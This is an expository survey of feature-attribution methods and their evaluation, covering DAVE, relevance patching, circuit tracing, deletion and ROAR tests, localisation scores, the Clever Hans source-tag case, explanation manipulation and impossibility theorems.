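Freezing makes the products add up, but pixel maps for vision transformers still tend to show the grid of patches. The network applies the same filters to every 16 × 16 patch, so the pattern repeats, as it does with strided convolutions. Wróbel and colleagues remove it by averaging. They flip, rotate or shift the photograph, add noise, compute the frozen map's weights, and undo the flip, rotation or shift on those weights. The average over 50 such copies then multiplies the original pixels:

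$$\text{DAVE}(X) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\varepsilon}\big[\tau^{-1}\big(W(\tau(X + \varepsilon))\big)\big] \odot X.$$

Here $\tau$ is the change of position, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and $W$ contains the frozen map's weight for every pixel. Features of the object move with the photograph, so they line up again when we undo the change. The patch grid stays fixed in the network's input, so undoing the change moves it to a different place each time, and it averages out.

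Some of these copies are quite different from the photograph, although Wróbel and colleagues describe them as a small neighbourhood of it. The copies are rotated by up to 20 degrees and shifted by up to a tenth of the image, and half are mirror images. For standard transformers, the strongest noise setting halves the pixel values and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.87. The averaged weights therefore describe the network's behaviour on many altered images, and their products with the original pixels no longer have to add up to the logit.

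DAVE was tested on ImageNet photographs in two ways. The grid test combines four photographs of different classes into one image and measures how much of the positive attribution for a class falls on the photograph of that class. A uniform map would score 25%. The box test measures how much falls inside a box drawn around the object. Chefer-LRP, a method from 2021, combines relevance with attention maps and works at patch resolution.

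| Method | Grid, ViT-B/16 | Grid, DeiT-III | Box, ViT-B/16 | Box, DeiT-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.7% | 30.0% | 55.3% | 67.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3% | 31.5% | 56.0% | 68.1% |
| AttnLRP | 58.4% | 53.8% | 60.8% | 77.7% |
| Chefer-LRP | 55.0% | 52.3% | 80.8% | 81.9% |
| DAVE | 60.2% | 65.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% |

Gradient times input is barely better than a uniform map in the grid test. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies, as DAVE does, but scores only a little higher than gradient times input, so this averaging alone doesn't explain DAVE's result. The comparison doesn't include freezing without averaging, so it's unclear how much each step contributes. DAVE's lead is large on DeiT-III and small on ViT-B/16, where Chefer-LRP does better than DAVE in the box test.

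Wróbel and colleagues also deleted pixels from the least to the most important. On both networks, the class probability fell least with DAVE's ranking. This result is more relevant to finding out what produced a score.

### Linear attribution inside language models

Researchers who study language models similarly want to know which internal components produced an answer. Their standard experiment is activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, replace one component's activation in the first run with its activation from the second, and measure how the output changes. This requires a separate run for every component.

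Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If $n$ is a component's activation and $\mathcal L$ is the quantity measured at the output, the estimate is

$$\big(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}}\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial n}.$$

Attribution patching is gradient times input with the second prompt as a reference, and it has the same problem with normalisation. Suppose we patch the first entry of (3, 1) with −1. The first normalised output falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2. The gradient is zero, so attribution patching predicts no change. With the spread frozen, the slope is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.5 × (−4) = −2, which is correct. The gradient can be more accurate for smaller changes. If we patch in 2 instead, the output doesn't change, but the frozen slope predicts −0.5.

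*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in the attribution patching formula with the coefficient from relevance propagation. The method treats attention weights, the standard deviation used in normalisation and the GELU's multiplier as constants. Where a model multiplies two activations, each gets half the credit. Relevance patching needs the same number of passes through the model as attribution patching.

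They compared both estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Anna gave a ball to", where the model should continue with "Tom". The second prompt in each pair swaps the names' roles. In all eight models, relevance patching agreed better with the real interventions overall. The difference was largest in the fully connected blocks of GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects and relevance patching had 0.956. The improvement was smaller for the outputs of attention layers. A high correlation means the method found the right pattern of large and small effects, but the predicted sizes could still all be too large or too small.

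The same paper applied the method to sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, on the task of choosing between forms such as "like" and "likes". Rezaei Jafari and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring features, replaced everything else with its average activation, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. About 100 features accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Relevance patching chose features about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps, using a fraction of the computation.

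The autoencoders don't reproduce activations perfectly. Removing the leftover error terms in the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, severely damaged performance. A list of the important features can therefore look complete even though part of the calculation depends on error terms that no feature represents.

Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in 2025, uses a substitute model. It replaces the fully connected blocks with networks trained to imitate them using sparse features, and adds error terms so that the substitute reproduces the original's output on one prompt. It then freezes the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values for that prompt. Only fixed weights now connect the features, so a feature's pre-activation is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens, errors and biases, just like the pre-activation of a single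 unit.

These contributions are exact for the frozen substitute. In the original model, changing a feature can also change where later heads attend, and the sum of contributions leaves this out. To find out whether one feature affects another, researchers still have to change the first in the original model and measure the effect on the second.

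## Testing heatmaps against interventions and known answers

We can also check a heatmap by intervention, altering the regions it ranks highest and running the network again. Many of the comparisons so far used this kind of test. Others compared the heatmap with a known answer, such as the outline of the object in the photograph. Both kinds of test can score a map too high or too low.

### Deletion and insertion

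In a deletion test, we replace the regions of a photograph with a neutral colour one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and record the network's probability for the class after each replacement. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the regions in the same order. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularised both tests in 2018. The usual summary is the area under each probability curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

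Here is an invented example with four regions.

| Procedure | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete head, body, grass, sky | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Insert head, body, grass, sky | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| Delete sky, grass, body, head | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.725 |

Both tests depend only on the order of the regions. A map with scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1 gets the same areas under the curves as a map with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the tests can't be used to check whether the scores are correct contributions. Deletion measures whether the network needed a region, while insertion measures whether the region was enough. With the network that recognises a dog from either ear, deleting one ear changes nothing, but restoring one raises the probability at once.

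### What replaces the deleted pixels

A photograph with blacked-out patches is unlike anything in the training data. If the probability drops, we can't tell whether the loss of the original pixels or the patches themselves caused it.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, measured how much the replacement matters on 100 ImageNet photographs with MobileNet, a compact image classifier. For each percentage $k$, they measured the accuracy after deleting the $k$% of input values with the lowest attribution, and compared it to the accuracy after deleting all the other values instead. They combined these differences into a score, which is 1 if the ranking perfectly separates necessary from unnecessary values and 0 if it doesn't separate them at all.

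| Method | Deleted values set to zero | Deleted values blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.05 | 0.41 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | −0.02 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, one step | −0.05 | 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Grad-CAM ranked first when pixels were set to zero and last when they were blurred. Oliva and Lago-Fernández explain that pixel-level maps are scattered, so zeroing the pixels they rank lowest leaves specks all over the image. The network's confidence then collapses even if those pixels had not mattered. Grad-CAM's regions are compact, so zeroing creates few artificial edges.

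The reference input probably explains some of the reversal too. With a reference of zero, one-step integrated gradients equals gradient times input, and the two methods tie in the first column. They differ in the second, so the reference must have changed, presumably to the blurred photograph. Integrated gradients would then have explained the same change that the test made. Blurring also introduces a bias, because a 15 × 15 pixel blur removes less from a compact region than blacking it out does.

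The results also depend on the path from the empty picture to the photograph. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) compared pairs of images showing the same object on different backgrounds. The method starts each pair from a common blurred image, gradually reveals both images, and records the difference between their scores at each step. If the final difference is large enough to matter, recorded differences with the same sign count as evidence and those with the opposite sign count as contradiction. If the final difference is negligible, all the recorded differences count as fragility. For example, differences of 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and finally 0.4 give averages of 0.2 for evidence and 0.05 for contradiction over the four steps, which add up to the average absolute difference of 0.25.

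Lei You applied this to 72 classifiers on ImageNet-9, a dataset made for studying backgrounds, and revealed the same pairs in two ways, by fading in the whole image and by revealing it patch by patch. The total response was about 1.8 times as large with patches as with fading. Evidence barely changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. The two methods ranked the models by total response in almost unrelated orders, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.26 for two kinds of background change. Their rankings by evidence agreed much more closely, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.77. A large response in a perturbation test can therefore come mostly from half-revealed images.

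In pairs of cases with nearly equal total response, the largest of the three components matched a behaviour that the model showed 96.4% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the total alone. The total can't be used to tell which of the three behaviours is present, so 35.0% is close to guessing and a weak baseline. Comparing the two finished images worked better than the evidence component for finding images on which the model depended on the background. The comparison scored 0.960 and the evidence component 0.930, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

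### Methods that search for a good score

Some recent methods optimise nearly the same quantity that the test measures. They divide a photograph into regions, try many combinations, and keep those that give the class the highest probability. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most. With 64 regions, this takes about 4,000 runs of the network per photograph. The paper adds TRACE, which first samples many sets of a fixed size to look for a good one, favouring regions that keep appearing in the best sets.

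On correctly classified photographs, TRACE improved the greedy search's insertion area from 0.843 to 0.868 for the image encoder CLIP ViT-L/14. For CLIP RN101, the insertion area also improved, from 0.668 to 0.685, but the deletion area, which should be small, worsened from 0.046 to 0.072. ResNet-101 showed the same pattern. In these experiments, the search scored sets of image regions only on whether they were sufficient for the class, so it improved insertion but worsened deletion.

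Gu and colleagues also used TRACE to correct wrong answers by two language models that accept images. The models had been asked whether an object was in a picture. Showing only the selected regions corrected 255 of 270 answers for one model and 288 of 300 for the other. But the search had tried many partly hidden pictures and kept the best one, so these corrections don't show that the model had relied on those regions when it answered wrongly.

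### Remove and retrain

One way to deal with unfamiliar images is to train a new network on them, as in remove and retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and others proposed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They made a heatmap for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with a constant, trained a new network on the altered training images, and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on images altered in the same way, a drop in accuracy should mean that the replacement removed useful information.

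"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks on the altered images for each heatmap method, removal level and dataset. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.68% with intact photographs and still reached 63.53% when retrained on images with a random 90% of the pixels removed. Most of the sharp drop in an ordinary deletion test, which doesn't retrain the network, can therefore come from unfamiliar images rather than lost information.

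Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad didn't help either, but two of its variants did much better than random. One averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and the other uses their variance.

ROAR takes a lot of compute because it retrains the model for every test. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels of pixel removal with three runs each, or 120 training runs, and used the small images of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have needed too much compute. Integrated gradients did poorly in that test despite satisfying completeness, while Grad-CAM did well. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found on the same dataset that when integrated gradients or guided backpropagation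 chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone.

A result like this doesn't show that the original network ignored those pixels. As *GANMEX* (2020) points out, ROAR measures new models instead of the one we want to explain, so it mainly shows which features of the dataset are useful. Suppose a network recognises horses by a caption in the corner, and a heatmap correctly highlights the caption. If we remove the caption and retrain, the new network can learn to recognise the horse itself and may be just as accurate, in which case the correct heatmap gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

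Retraining also favours some kinds of map over others. A new network can often infer a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't recover a whole missing patch this way. In the 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10, smoothing one method's maps brought its results up to those of the best methods. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) studied this effect on three datasets in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They processed finished maps without using the model or the data. Such processing can't add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR scores. Blurrier maps consistently did better. The same pattern appeared in ROAD, a variant that avoids retraining by filling the gaps less conspicuously. A higher ROAR score therefore doesn't by itself show that a map describes the network better.

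### Localisation tests

Localisation tests compare the map with an object's outline and don't alter the photograph. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies on the object. A stricter measure, familiar from the earlier comparisons, is the share of positive attribution inside the object's outline $G$:

$$\frac{\sum_{p \in G} \max(R_p, 0)}{\sum_{p} \max(R_p, 0)}.$$

If a map assigns a total of 6 to a dog and 4 to the grass, the dog's share is 0.6. A map with the same positive value everywhere would score the fraction of the image that the dog covers, so 0.6 is a good score for a small dog but a poor one for a dog that fills most of the picture.

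Localisation tests assume that the network used the object. Oliva and Lago-Fernández kept only the top 1% of input values in several photographs and measured the network's confidence. In one photograph of a parachutist, Grad-CAM's top values all lay in the blue sky, outside the box around the object, so its localisation score was zero. But keeping only those values gave a confidence of 0.96 in "parachute". The network had apparently learned to associate blue sky with parachutes. In another parachutist photograph, Grad-CAM again highlighted only the sky, but the sky was grey and the confidence fell to 0.01.

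The localisation score was also misleading for a photograph of a building at sunset, but in the opposite direction from the blue-sky photograph. The box contained 91% of Grad-CAM's top values, but many of these were on the orange sky that the box also enclosed, and keeping the top-valued pixels gave a confidence of only 0.04.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, examined whether larger networks produce better-placed heatmaps. They compared 11 models, from DenseNet-121 with 7 million parameters to a vision transformer with 303 million, using five attribution methods. One of their measures selects as many top-ranked pixels as the outline contains and calculates the fraction that fall inside it. A random ranking would score the fraction of the image that the outline covers.

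| Dataset | Average share of image inside outline | Fraction of top pixels inside, all models and methods | Classification performance (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.195 to 0.377 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.293 to 0.458 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.009 to 0.033 | 0.77 to 0.87 |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Of the 90 statistical tests of model size, 48 showed no significant difference. The largest model in a family came first in 11, and a smaller model matched or beat it in the other 31. Most of the differences were tiny.

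This is good evidence against assuming that a larger model's maps will match human outlines better. But many of the scores were close to what a random ranking would give, so an improvement would have been hard to detect. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models for collapsed lungs may have used cues outside the outlines. The maps could also be wrong, or the outlines may be too small for a coarse map to hit. Altering the X-rays could distinguish between these explanations, which localisation scores can't do.

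### The horse classifier and the source tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used heatmaps to find a hidden fault in an image classifier, then confirmed it by altering images. They trained a Fisher vector classifier, which labels an image from a statistical summary of its local features, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset of 9,963 photographs. It recognised horses well, as did a neural network trained on the same data.

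Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector classifier it highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag, a line of text crediting the photograph's origin. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that it gave away the class.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's decision but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits established that the classifier relied on the tag, as the heatmap had suggested.

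Looking at maps one by one doesn't work for a large dataset, so they also grouped similar maps automatically. For horses, this produced four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, hurdles and other riding equipment, and tags in wide pictures. The grouping also exposed a fault in the neural network that people had missed when they inspected its maps for all 20 classes. The network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding added to make pictures square, which was usually plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

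The source tag was in some ways an easy case, because it is visible, stays in a corner and is obviously irrelevant to horses. Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim (2022) tested harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added artificial cues to the training images of certain classes and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then checked whether explanations would reveal this reliance to someone who didn't know the cue. They tested attribution maps, explanations based on concepts and explanations based on influential training examples.

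None of them worked reliably. The hardest cues to detect were those not visible as a distinct object, such as a blurred background. A heatmap that highlights the background doesn't show whether the blur or the scenery mattered. Someone who doesn't suspect the cue may also inspect only images without it, where a faulty model's heatmap can look normal. Attribution maps also seemed to show dependence on cues that the model didn't use.

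These findings limit how far we can generalise from the horse case, though they don't contradict it. We can test for a tag we already suspect by editing images, with or without a heatmap, but we need the heatmap to find a cue we don't yet suspect. Grouping heatmaps helps with cues that appear in an unusual place, as the padding did, but we have no reason to expect it to reveal a cue spread evenly over the picture.

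### Changing the map without changing the prediction

A user might also want similar photographs to have similar maps. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, call it crucial that attributions change little when a small change to the input doesn't affect the decision. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2019) that common methods lack this property. They altered ImageNet and CIFAR-10 pictures in ways a person could hardly see, choosing the alterations to change the map as much as possible while keeping the predicted class. One version of the attack lowered the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest. The maps changed dramatically for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

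Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues went further in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) by choosing the new map in advance. If $h(x)$ is the map for image $x$, $g(x)$ the network's output and $h^t$ the desired map, they searched for an altered image $x'$ that makes

$$\lVert h(x') - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2$$

small. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output almost the same, with $\gamma$ setting the balance. They could give a photograph the map of a completely different picture. The attack worked on all six methods they tried, including guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and PatternAttribution.

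Their explanation is geometric. All the images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. As we move along the surface, the output stays constant, but the gradient turns wherever the surface bends. In two dimensions, suppose the surface is a circle. Moving a distance of 0.157 along a circle of radius 10 turns the gradient by 0.9 degrees, but on a circle of radius 0.1 the same move turns it by 90 degrees. In general, if $n(x)$ is the gradient scaled to unit length,

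$$\lVert n(x') - n(x) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(x, x'),$$

where $d$ is the distance along the surface and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature on the way. Training mainly fixes the network's output at the training images, so the surface between them can bend sharply in many directions.

A ReLU network has zero curvature within each linear region and infinite curvature at the boundaries. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace the ReLU with the softplus function, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta t})$, which turns the kink into a curve. Its second derivative at zero is $\beta/4$, so a small $\beta$ gives a gentle bend. Heatmaps made with a small $\beta$ were much harder to manipulate, but they describe a smoothed version of the network instead of the network itself.

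Someone who wants to hide a model's reliance on a forbidden cue could exploit this weakness. But a changed map isn't necessarily wrong. If the gradient is different at the altered image, a gradient map should differ too. Likewise, in the two-input network, a tiny change in $x_1$ reversed the sign of its credit. Such a map may hold for only a tiny neighbourhood of one photograph, so it is a mistake to treat it as a description of all similar photographs.

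### An impossibility theorem

Better attribution methods can't remove all of these difficulties. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) considers someone who uses a map to decide between two claims about a model, for example that slightly raising a certain input raises the output, or that it lowers it.

Functions with a single input show the problem. Take a reference of 0 and an actual input of 1.

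| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution to $x$ | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $4\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 6\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Completeness gives the first three models the same attribution of 1, although a small increase in $x$ raises the output of the first, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. In the last model, $x$ has an attribution of 0 even though the output strongly depends on it.

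The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear, as integrated gradients and Shapley values are. It also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, one that can combine different behaviour near the input with the same attributions. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Under these assumptions, any rule for deciding between the two claims from the attributions satisfies, in the worst case,

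$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

Sensitivity is the rate at which the rule accepts true claims, and specificity is the rate at which it rejects false ones. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the rule can't be guaranteed to do better than chance.

This means that such attributions alone cannot reliably show how the output will respond to small changes to the input. That matters in the search for spurious features, if the goal is to find out whether the output would change with the feature. It also matters for recourse, where a rejected loan applicant wants to know which change would reverse the decision.

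Despite the theorem, attributions from a complete method still correctly divide up the difference in the network's output between the photograph and the reference, which is enough if that difference is what we want to explain. We can also still say that certain contributions added up to a unit's pre-activation, because that describes a calculation the network has already done. Plain gradients aren't complete, but they give the slope at the input, though that slope may change a short distance away. The theorem requires a richer class of models than linear ones, in which attributions and slopes are tied together. It is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often attributions mislead on networks trained in the usual way.

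Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can answer the question better than a complicated attribution method. For the horse classifier, that meant removing the tag from the image and running the model again.
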